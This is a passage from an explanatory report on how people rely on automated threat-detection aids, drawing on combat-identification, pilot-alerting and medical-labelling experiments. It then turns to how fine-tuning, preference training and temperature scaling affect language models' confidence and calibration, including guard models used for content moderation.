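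These rates seem to mean that students made errors on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. If they had ignored the aid, the two rates should have been about equal, unless the aid happened to fail on the harder slides. So the aid influenced them. They may also have trusted it too much, but even someone who used the aid perfectly would follow it into some errors, and whether 27% is too high depends on how many.

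### What an ideal user would do

Suppose an aid has a hit rate H and a false-positive rate F. An alarm from it is H/F times as likely for a threat as for a harmless item. Silence is (1 − H)/(1 − F) times as likely. A person working alone should flag an item when the likelihood ratio of their own evidence, L(x), is greater than β. If the aid's errors are independent of the person's, the ratios multiply, and the rule becomes

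after an alarm: flag if L(x) × H/F > β

after silence: flag if L(x) × (1 − H)/(1 − F) > β

With two equal bell curves, this amounts to a change in the person's criterion:

c after an alarm = [ln β − ln(H/F)] / d′

c after silence = [ln β + ln((1 − F)/(1 − H))] / d′

Here d′ measures how well the person can tell threats from non-threats without the aid. The person should be more willing to flag an item when the aid sounds an alarm and less willing when it is silent, and the size of this shift should depend on the aid's reliability. The shift is smaller for people with a high d′ because they need less help. The person's own evidence, if strong enough, can always outweigh the aid.

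The table applies the formulas to a person with a d′ of 1.75 when half the items are threats and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Aid is right | Criterion shifts by | Person errs when aid is wrong | Person errs when aid is right | Person with aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 81% |
| 60% | 0.23 | 26% | 13% | 82% |
| 75% | 0.63 | 40% | 7% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.26 | 65% | 2% | 92% |

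An ideal user of the best aid makes the same error as the aid 65% of the time when the aid is wrong. Accepting these errors lets the user be right nearly every time the aid is right, which is worthwhile because the aid is seldom wrong. A higher rate of misuse (following the aid when it is wrong) than of disuse (ignoring it when it is right) therefore does not prove that people trust an aid too much.

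The students' rates of 27% and 13%, averaged over all three aids, are almost exactly what an ideal user of the worst aid would produce. An ideal user would average about 44% and 7% over the three aids. This suggests that the students' main fault was disuse, meaning that they gave the better aids too little weight. The inference depends on the d′ of 1.75, which is only the value that best fits the two rates, and on the assumption that the students' errors were independent of the aid's.

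An experiment designed to compare people with ideal users points the same way. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants did a detection task with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a d′ of about 3. If it passes on graded evidence and its errors are independent of the person's, the best possible team has

d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

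so a person with a d′ of 1.75 could reach almost 3.5 with this aid, and could get 3 just by copying it. The measured teams did poorly. They came close to the least efficient of the models that the researchers used for comparison, and they combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people are prejudiced against machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. They found high disuse of both advisors. Patriot crews, who were trained to trust the software, seem to have relied on it too much, so training may matter more than any general human tendency.

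### Aids that can only recognize friends

In several Canadian experiments, people played infantry soldiers in a modified video game and were told to shoot enemies and spare friends. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 people guarded a checkpoint as figures came into view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming their rifles. Each participant did the task under three conditions: unaided, with an identify-friend-foe (IFF) device on the rifle, and with blue-force tracking, a handheld map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. The IFF device lit up blue when the player queried a friend and otherwise stayed dark.

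Both aids raised the hit rate and lowered the false-positive rate, improving discrimination about equally. They gave the players information that the players could not get by looking at the figures.

In a second experiment with 24 people, Bryant and Smith made the map lag 10 seconds behind events. The hit rate stayed above 90%, but players shot significantly more friends. A friend who had just walked into view might have no dot at their current position. Players probably took the missing dot as a sign of an enemy, much as the crew of USS Gettysburg did with a missing IFF reply. When the map returned to real time, false positives fell back to their original level.

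Bryant and Smith found that players became more willing to shoot, but found no reliable change in d′. However, if the hit rate really stayed the same while false positives rose, d′ must also have fallen. The experiment may have been too small to detect the drop.

After being warned about the map's delay, players could have relied on it less, but they shot about as many friendlies as they had without the warning. The warned round always came second, so habit may have contributed. The result is still discouraging for efforts to compensate for a faulty aid by warning users about its faults.

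*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) found a similar asymmetry among soldiers firing live ammunition. Twelve military police wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. Visibility and reliability both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither had a significant effect on how many threats they missed. That makes sense if the aid could only confirm friends, since its failures would remove evidence that a target was friendly. But with 12 soldiers, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest effect on misses.

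Unreliable visual cues impaired performance less than the delayed map did. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), 30 people played ten rounds of 20 figures, half of them enemies. The two sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether the figure paused. In eight of the rounds, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had one feature that belonged to the other side. These mismatches did not reliably change how well the players told friends from enemies. The players slightly adjusted their criterion for shooting, tending to shoot more readily when some enemies looked partly like friends and less readily when some friends looked partly like enemies.

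The other three features remained correct for every figure, which may be why one misleading feature did so little harm. But the players shot 15% to 25% of the friends in every round, including the two with no misleading feature. People can make many false positives even when they have sufficient evidence.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The ideal user has to know the aid's hit and false-positive rates, which real users often don't know. Greg Jamieson's group at the University of Toronto and Justin Hollands of Defence R&D Canada studied whether telling people these rates would help. Bryant (2009) summarizes their work in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The aid simulated a rifle-mounted interrogator that exchanges signals with a device on a friendly soldier's helmet. As with aircraft, the lack of a reply did not prove that the target was an enemy.

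How often people agree with an aid is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, because they may have reached the same verdict alone. The researchers instead calculated the best criterion for each condition from the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, and compared it with the criterion that participants actually used. A person whose criterion moves less than it should is relying on the aid too little, and one whose criterion moves too far is relying on it too much.

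Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability. They trusted the aid more when they thought it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it, so a wrong estimate could lead them to rely on it too much or too little. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance both became more appropriate.

Another experiment varied how the aid switched on and how it presented its answer. These changes affected participants' trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it. Survey results showing that reviewers trust an aid are therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

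The group also tested ways to display the aid's reliability during the task. A symbol that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell improved discrimination. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its verdict than when it showed the two separately.

These results seem to conflict with those from the delayed map, where a warning was useless. One possible explanation is that the user can tell from a stated reliability how far to move the criterion, as the formula requires, but can't tell this from a warning about a 10-second delay. Before each figure disappears, the player has to work out where a friend would have been 10 seconds earlier and whether one of the dots might belong to that figure.

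People also respond to an aid's stated confidence. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection task with an aid that was described as an expert or a novice and had a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. Participants were more willing to comply with the aid when it was described as an expert and its stated confidence was high. Relying on stated confidence is sensible if it is calibrated. If training has inflated it, reviewers will shift their decision criterion too far, and those who follow stated confidence more closely will be misled more.

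### Alarms and silence

Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance in its narrower sense means relaxing when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced this distinction, which matters because false positives and misses affect people differently. False positives mainly reduce compliance, as people act on alarms more slowly or ignore them altogether, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. After misses, people learn that silence isn't safe, so they keep checking the raw data themselves and have less attention for their other work.

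Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested both effects on student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, which simulated flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. An alert flagged these conflicts and was right about 75% of the time. It made equal numbers of misses and false positives for the first 12 pilots. For another 12, the researchers lowered its threshold so it made four times as many false positives as misses.

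Under the person-plus-aid formula, an ideal pilot would comply less with alarms from the lower-threshold alert and rely more on its silence. In the basic on-off version, the first alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and wrongly flagged 10 of 34 harmless aircraft, so an alarm multiplied the odds of a conflict by 2.7 and silence divided them by 3.2. The lower-threshold alert caught 42 of the 46 conflicts and wrongly flagged 16 of the 34 harmless aircraft, so an alarm multiplied the odds by only 1.9, but silence divided them by 6.1.

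The pilots' reliance changed as expected. With fewer misses, their average error on the flying task fell by about 11%. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect was mixed. Pilots with the second alert took about a second longer to respond when the flying task was easy, but response times did not differ overall. Wickens and Colcombe judged that compliance as well as reliance had gone up with the on-off version.

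Surprisingly, pilots with the second alert were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. Their d′ was 3.38, against 1.89 for pilots with the first, although the alerts' own d′ values were similar, at about 1.5 and 1.3. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave the conflicts more time to develop on the display, but they acknowledge that this large benefit is partly unexplained. Each group also had only 12 pilots, and no pilot used both alerts.

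This result suggests that false positives don't always make people perform worse. But more than half of the aircraft in this experiment were real conflicts, and about 70% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of aircraft were on a conflicting course and the second alert had the same hit and false-positive rates, an alarm would raise the probability of a conflict from 1% to only about 2%. A pilot could reasonably learn to pay little attention to such alarms.

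Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their results to such cases. They also describe an earlier analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, in which a person with an aid could outperform the person alone only if the aid's false-positive rate was fairly low. But designers usually set a low threshold, which raises the false-positive rate, because they think misses are worse than false alarms. When threats are rare, a low threshold produces many alarms for each real threat. Users may then stop responding and miss the additional threats that the aid detects.

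The pilots also tried a graded alarm, which separated urgent warnings from doubtful ones by adding a middle level for aircraft that would only just enter or only just avoid the three-mile zone. It brought no general benefit and sometimes slowed responses or worsened flying. The dimming symbol in the Toronto work was more successful, so how a display shows uncertainty may matter as much as whether it does.

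### When threats are rare

Rarity also affects people directly, because they miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have found this low-prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and harmless ones. The students knew what share of the images were blasts but got no feedback on their answers during the main test. As blasts became rarer, students wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless cells but missed a larger share of blasts. They missed 51.1% of the blasts when blasts made up 10% of the images.

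A labeller with a d′ of 2 who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 54% of the blasts (cancerous cells) at that base rate, so missing half of them isn't necessarily a lapse. If missing a blast is nine times as bad as a false positive, the same labeller should miss only 16%. An organization that pays or scores people for accuracy on a stream of rare threats is therefore encouraging them to miss threats, even if it tells them that catching every one is important.

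Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues took random sets of seven answers for each image and used the majority verdict. This usually reduced mistakes, but for blasts at 10% prevalence it increased the miss rate. Voting amplifies the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong because people's threshold for reporting a threat is too high. If seven people make independent errors, the majority misses 29% of threats when each person misses 40%, but 71% when each misses 60%.

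Expecting an attack can move the threshold the other way. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village. Before each round, they read a briefing that sometimes mentioned a general threat. The warning made them report more enemies. The share of real enemies they identified did not rise significantly, and the rise in false positives was marginally significant. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, give the example of a pilot who has heard that only enemy forces are north of a river and fires too soon at the first thing he sees there. They want soldiers to train under gradually increasing stress and to practise dealing with mistaken expectations.

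An aid can also create a mistaken expectation. In the dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues, each participant first diagnosed 120 patients alone and could then change the answer after seeing the aid's advice. The balanced model gave advice on half of the patients, and the skewed model, trained on too many dengue cases, gave advice on the other half. The participants knew that dengue was very rare.

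Participants were wary of the skewed model. When their first answer was wrong and the model's advice was right, they switched to the right answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced model. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the skewed model and 58% with the balanced one. They had apparently noticed that the skewed model gave the same diagnosis too often, and they discounted its correct advice as well as its wrong advice. Considerable scepticism was justified, because the researchers had made half of all the advice wrong.

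The skewed model still influenced participants. Over the trials, they chose dengue more and more often in their first answers, before they had seen any advice on that patient. With the balanced model, they chose it less often over time. Asking reviewers for a verdict before they see the aid's probably reduces automation bias on any one case, but it can't guarantee an independent opinion from someone who has spent weeks learning from the aid what threats look like.

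### How labellers' errors reach the model

The people who label a model's training examples face the same problem as the reviewers. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images to be labelled were blasts. These were mixed with images whose answers were known, and users received feedback on those. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some groups and 50% for others. Some users gave yes-or-no answers and others gave probabilities.

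When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the harmless cells. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false-positive rate, although the images to be labeled were the same. The feedback therefore shifted people's thresholds, and an organization can use it to shift them deliberately.

The researchers also corrected the probabilities with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

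ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability that a person or group gave, and f(p) is the corrected probability. The parameter α stretches or compresses the log-odds, and β (not the same as the β in the threshold rule) shifts them all up or down. The researchers fitted both parameters to the images with known answers.

Correcting each person's answers separately, with feedback at 20%, raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. Better calibration can have this effect when threats are rare. If a blurry cell is more likely to be harmless than cancerous, a well-calibrated probability that it is cancerous is below 50%, so a 50% cut-off will miss it if it is cancerous. Anyone who cares more about misses than about false positives needs a lower cut-off, even if the probabilities are right.

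Averaging nine corrected answers left the miss rate at about 55%. Correcting the average cut it to about 9%, while only about 3% of harmless cells were wrongly flagged. As long as α is positive, the correction keeps the images in the same order, so correcting the average could not have improved discrimination. The averages had already separated blasts from harmless cells quite well, but many blasts sat just below the cut-off. Discovering this requires images with known answers, and discovering the same problem in a military or cybersecurity model also requires cases with known answers.

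Epping and colleagues then used each set of labels to fine-tune GoogLeNet, a general image-recognition network. With feedback at 20%, the yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and the models trained on them missed 24%, so the models picked up most of the labellers' bias. Models fine-tuned on the corrected averages missed the fewest blasts. Every set of models was worse calibrated than the labels it was trained on.

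The researchers could measure all this because specialists had established the right answers separately. A developer who has only the labellers' answers will use them to test the model as well as to train it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test items are threats, and the labellers miss 28% of them, or 56, but make no other errors. A perfect detector would flag those 56 threats, and the test would count them all as false positives, giving the detector a false positive rate of 6.5%. A detector that had learned to miss the same 56 threats would get a perfect score.

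### What a reviewer can repair

It is tempting to treat a person who checks every alarm as a remedy for a poor detector. How much the check adds depends on whether the reviewer and the detector make the same mistakes. Suppose they have equal discrimination, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The best way of combining their evidence gives

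d′ of the team = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If a reviewer and a detector each have a d′ of 2, together they reach 2.83 when their errors are independent, 2.31 when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 2.05 when ρ is 0.9. At a hit rate of 84%, their combined false-positive rates are about 3%, 10% and 15%, compared with 16% for either alone. Even a careful reviewer therefore adds almost nothing if they tend to be fooled by the same things as the detector.

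None of these experiments directly compared reviewers who had independent evidence with reviewers who had only the detector's image and verdict, but several suggest that new evidence helps. The rifle-mounted IFF device and the real-time map gave players information they couldn't see for themselves, and both increased hits while reducing false positives. The pilots who responded more slowly may have benefited from seeing more of each aircraft's path.

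The blood-cell labellers complicate this, because they all looked at the same images. The individuals' error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5, while the corrected averages of nine answers imply about 3.2. A second look at the same evidence can therefore help a lot if people judge separately and their errors differ. Nine such people would have reached about 4.5 if their errors had been fully independent, and averaging could not fix the threshold they shared.

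People who have independent evidence also don't always use it well. The teams in the benchmarking experiment had an excellent aid and their own observations, but they still combined the two badly. A reviewer who sees the detector's result first also has to work out how much of their own impression comes from it.

A reviewer who sees only the alarms cannot correct a detector's misses. The detector in the earlier example raised 585 alarms over 10,000 items and caught 90 of the 100 threats, so the other 10 never reach the reviewer. A reviewer with an independent d′ of 2 and a balanced threshold will confirm about 76 of the real threats and 79 of the 495 false positives. Real threats then make up 49% of the confirmed alarms, compared with 15% of the original alarms, but the reviewer has also rejected 14 real threats, which raises the number missed from 10 to 24.

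Even that is optimistic, because the 495 harmless items all looked enough like threats to set off the detector, and many of them may look like threats to a person too. If the reviewer's d′ on such items is only 1, they will confirm about 62 real threats and 153 false positives, so 71% of the alarms that pass review will still be false.

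## What fine-tuning does to a language model's confidence

Fine-tuning often inflates a language model's confidence, which can mislead reviewers, but in some experiments it has made confidence more accurate. The experiments used exam questions, trivia and content moderation tasks, not military threat data, and most of the models were small and well behind the best ones of late 2026, so applying the results to threat detectors is an inference.

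### Why training can keep raising confidence

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss on each training example:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

The average of this loss over many examples is the cross-entropy. In a two-way choice, the model is right when it gives the correct answer more than half the probability. Beyond that point, accuracy on the example can't improve, but the loss still falls from 0.51 at a probability of 60% to 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The gradient on the model's log-odds is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct answer, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the log-odds, without making the model any better at telling threats from harmless items.

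This certainty is justified on the training examples, because the model now gets them right, but it may not be justified on new items. For example, a model might classify every training example correctly but only 85% of new items, yet be equally confident in all its answers.

| Confidence | Loss on training examples | Loss on new items | Overconfidence on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.16 | 0.42 | none |
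| 90% | 0.11 | 0.43 | 5 points |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14 points |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.04 | 15 points |

Training moves the model down the table, even though the top row is best for new items. If every training example were new to the model, the same loss would push its confidence towards 85%. Cross-entropy itself therefore doesn't reward overconfidence, which comes from fitting a limited set of examples too closely.

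In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on five tasks such as sorting news by topic. Before fine-tuning, the model's probabilities on four of the tasks were worse than those of a system that ignored the text and used only how common each category was. Fine-tuning greatly improved both the decisions and the probabilities. However, training to the end gave worse probabilities than choosing the number of training steps by the loss on held-out examples, though it often gave slightly better decisions.

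### Three measures of confidence

A language model's confidence can mean at least three things. The first is the probability it gives to the word "threat" as opposed to "harmless", which a developer can read from the model's output layer. The second is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The third is how often the model gives the same verdict when the developer runs the same question ten times with some randomness.

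Three measures of a model's confidence can differ for a single case. A model might give "threat" a probability of 99%, write that it is 90% sure, and answer "threat" in only seven runs out of ten. Fine-tuning on one-word verdicts directly affects that probability but gives the model no practice at writing a sensible confidence figure. A test of one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others, and developers should test the one that reviewers will see.

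### Preference training, then domain training

Developers usually start with a model that already has general training in following instructions and giving answers people like. Its confidence may be inflated before they add any examples of threats. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using three ways of explicitly asking the models for their confidence. The instruction-tuned versions were significantly worse calibrated, whatever chat format the researchers used.

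In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace overconfidence in aligned models to preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. If 70% of people prefer an answer, the model should favour it with a probability of 70%, but training tends to push the probability well above that. The researchers argue that the same effect extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

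Researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions about medicine, science and other subjects. After preference training, the models had an expected calibration error of 14% to 20%. The researchers chose these models because their calibration was notably poor, and they found that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. The experiment shows that preference-trained models can be badly overconfident, but it doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the problem is universal.

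Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 3,000 questions from the same sources. A light version, which trained only on the answers, cut ECE to between 2% and 7% and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. A heavier version also trained on the wording of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. It raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points over the starting models, but even with this penalty, ECE was higher than with the light version, at 5% to 10%. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90% and calibration was poor.

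The heavier version's gains in accuracy also mostly didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, a science test that neither version had trained on, and its ECE there was higher than the light version's for all four models. A developer who chose the heavier version for its test score would have got less reliable confidence on unfamiliar questions, with almost no gain in accuracy. The two versions differ in what they were trained on as well as how much, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of too much training.

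Xiao and colleagues explain the pattern with a critical level of accuracy, above which a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. This can't be a strict limit, because anyone with enough labelled cases could replace each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that confidence, without lowering accuracy. The trade-off Xiao and colleagues measured is real, but it comes from how the models were trained and how little data there was to correct their confidence.

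### Examples the model already knows

If confidence keeps rising after an example is correctly classified, examples that the model could classify before fine-tuning should harm calibration the most. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, using Llama3-8B and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They asked the model each question several times to find out which ones it could already answer. Then they built six training sets of equal size, with the share of such questions ranging from none to all.

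Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, starting when only a fifth of the questions were known. When the model was trained only on known questions, its accuracy on the test set levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it was trained on unknown questions. Confidence also became less useful for spotting mistakes. After 600 steps, the area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions.

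A general model can probably already recognize a tank in an open field, so fine-tuning it on thousands of such pictures might make it much more confident but only slightly better at telling threats from non-threats. Removing familiar examples from the training data doesn't reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the questions the model already knew, calibration improved on one test and worsened on another.

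CogCalib keeps all the training examples but adds a term to the loss on those the model already knows, to discourage further certainty. It identifies these examples during training by their low loss. Unknown examples get the ordinary loss. Across the tasks, this cut Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) by 57% on average compared with standard fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, one version reduced ECE from 11.2% to 2.5%, while accuracy went from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the extra term to every example lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model needs the ordinary loss on material it hasn't learned yet. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

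Overconfidence may have causes other than overlap with earlier knowledge and distorted preferences. *BaseCal* (2026) also lists biased rewards and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases something the model learned earlier. A developer who finds an overconfident detector may not be able to tell which cause is responsible.

### Judging text safe or unsafe

The closest public analogue to a threat detector is a guard model, which labels messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine fine-tuned guard models on 12 datasets. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11% to 29%, and they tended to be overconfident. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The researchers didn't test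 the same models before fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much of the miscalibration was caused by fine-tuning.

WildGuard also shows that a model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. Its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are real, was 92.8% on prompts that attackers had designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Its ECE on the same prompts was 34.9%. A model with that F1 score gets at most 13% of its verdicts wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 13 points of the ECE. If both figures are right, most of the ECE came from confidence that was too low. Unfamiliar material can apparently make a model either overconfident or underconfident.

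*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compares three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on 500 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. One method was supervised fine-tuning on the verdict alone. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning, gave a verdict, and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the range over the three models. XSTest is a separate set of prompts that includes many hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

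| | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement | Reinforcement with calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74–82% | 84–88% | 88–89% | 88–90% |
| ECE | 16–24% | 4–5% | 11–12% | 7–9% |
| ECE on XSTest | 15–23% | 7–12% | 12–20% | 6–15% |

Supervised fine-tuning made these models much better calibrated, which is strong evidence that it doesn't always inflate confidence. The models started out extremely overconfident, so there was a lot to correct, as there was in the light training by Xiao and colleagues. But the supervised models answered immediately while the others reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

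The models' verdicts depended heavily on their reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues had the original models answer each question 64 times and found that 95% to nearly 100% of the verdicts had a probability above 99%. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another case that led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped at least 92% of the time, and its probability was again close to 100%. When such a model gives "threat" a probability of 99%, a reviewer can therefore conclude that the verdict follows from the reasoning, but not that the reasoning is likely to be correct.

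Reinforcement learning couldn't fix this, because the reward depended only on the verdict and the model rarely gave less confident answers that could be rewarded. The researchers therefore added a term that pushes the verdict's probability towards 100% after a right answer and towards an even split between the options after a wrong one. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) with little loss of accuracy on the moderation task.

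The added term still aims too high. If a model is right in a share r of similar two-way cases, the average target for its verdict is

r × 1 + (1 − r) × ½ = (1 + r) / 2

For verdicts that are right 80% of the time, this comes to 90%. The repair itself may therefore cause some of the remaining overconfidence.

### Whether confidence still tracks quality

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests whether better outputs still get higher confidence after fine-tuning. It covers six models, three tasks (translation, answering questions about a text, and school mathematics) and 12 ways of computing confidence from word probabilities or repeated answers. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which rises when discarding the least confident outputs leaves better ones. The paper calls this calibration, but the ratio measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, which is closer to discrimination.

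Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse after fine-tuning and 104 got better. These counts are probably misleading. Two of the 12 scores are the average probability of the words in an answer and their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. High entropy means low confidence. In all 18 pairings of model and task, the two scores changed by nearly the same amount in opposite directions. This would happen if the researchers had treated high entropy as high confidence, so that one change counted as both an improvement and a deterioration.

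After fine-tuning, average word probability alone became a better guide to quality in 13 of the 18 pairings and a worse one in five, four of them in mathematics. This comparison is rough, because some models weren't really attempting the task before fine-tuning. Between the first and last rounds of training, only two of the 216 changes for the worse were statistically significant.

The paper's evidence on individual answers is more useful. Between the first and last rounds, Llama 3.1-8B became more confident in 51% of its answers about texts while their quality fell. In 12%, its confidence fell while quality rose. Most of the other models also leaned towards overconfidence, though Flan-T5 leaned strongly towards underconfidence in translation. Confidence was slightly higher for questions that resembled the training examples, whether or not the answers were better. In a threat detector, the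 same effect would make it highly confident about a harmless object that looks like the training pictures.

The paper also reports that agreement-based scores become underconfident. That finding is doubtful because its main example, the variation between repeated answers, may have the same reversed sign.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning can also directly train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama3.1-70B each training question ten times. They took the most common answer and the share of runs that agreed with it, then looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. They trained each model to give the most common answer, with that accuracy rate as its confidence.

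Fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-4.1-mini's confidence estimates on new questions from the same sources. In school mathematics, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy didn't change significantly, since it had trained on its own answers. A threat detector trained this way would make about as many wrong calls as before, but a reviewer could find them more easily.

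The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | Right ranked above wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

On the questions about misconceptions, the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration got worse. Learning one kind of confidence judgment also didn't reliably improve another. Models that had learned to state their confidence as a number were no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks together gave better results in all three new subjects, but the expected calibration error (ECE) for misconceptions was still 0.13, higher than before training.

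Steyvers and colleagues also trained on raw agreement, without checking how often the answers were right. Right answers were ranked above wrong ones about as well, but ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. A model can learn from agreement which of its answers are less reliable, but turning that into an accurate percentage requires cases with known answers.

Fine-tuning a model for a specialist field has mixed effects on its confidence when the training doesn't target confidence. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models for health care, law and finance and scored how much probability they gave to true answers over common falsehoods. Gemma-2 2B fell from 0.53 to 0.46 after training on health care, while Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.43 to 0.46 after training on law or finance. Paramkusham calls this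 score "factual calibration", but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration.

### Temperature scaling

The commonest repair after training is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's log-odds by one number, the temperature T:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. With a temperature of 2, a confidence of 98% becomes about 88%. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples. This takes little compute, since there is only one number to find and the model's weights don't change.

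The labelled examples used to fit the correction must be ones the model hasn't trained on. Estienne and colleagues found that fitting it to the training examples changed nothing, because the model's confidence already matches its accuracy on them. Setting examples aside leaves fewer for fine-tuning, which is a problem when there are few to begin with. They therefore fine-tuned on 70% of the data and found T on the other 30%, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on all the data and applied the same T to it. This gave the best or nearly the best probabilities on all five tasks and did not change the error rate.

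Other results are less encouraging. For the four preference-trained models that Xiao and colleagues tested, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 14–20% to 6–11%, a smaller reduction than light domain training produced. In the OpenBookQA experiment by Wang and colleagues, it lowered ECE only from 11.2% to 9.9%, and the same temperature lowered ECE on psychology questions from 23.4% to 21.3%. A single temperature can't suit both familiar cases, where high confidence may be justified, and unfamiliar ones, where it isn't. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to uses that match the data and prompts on which they fitted the correction.

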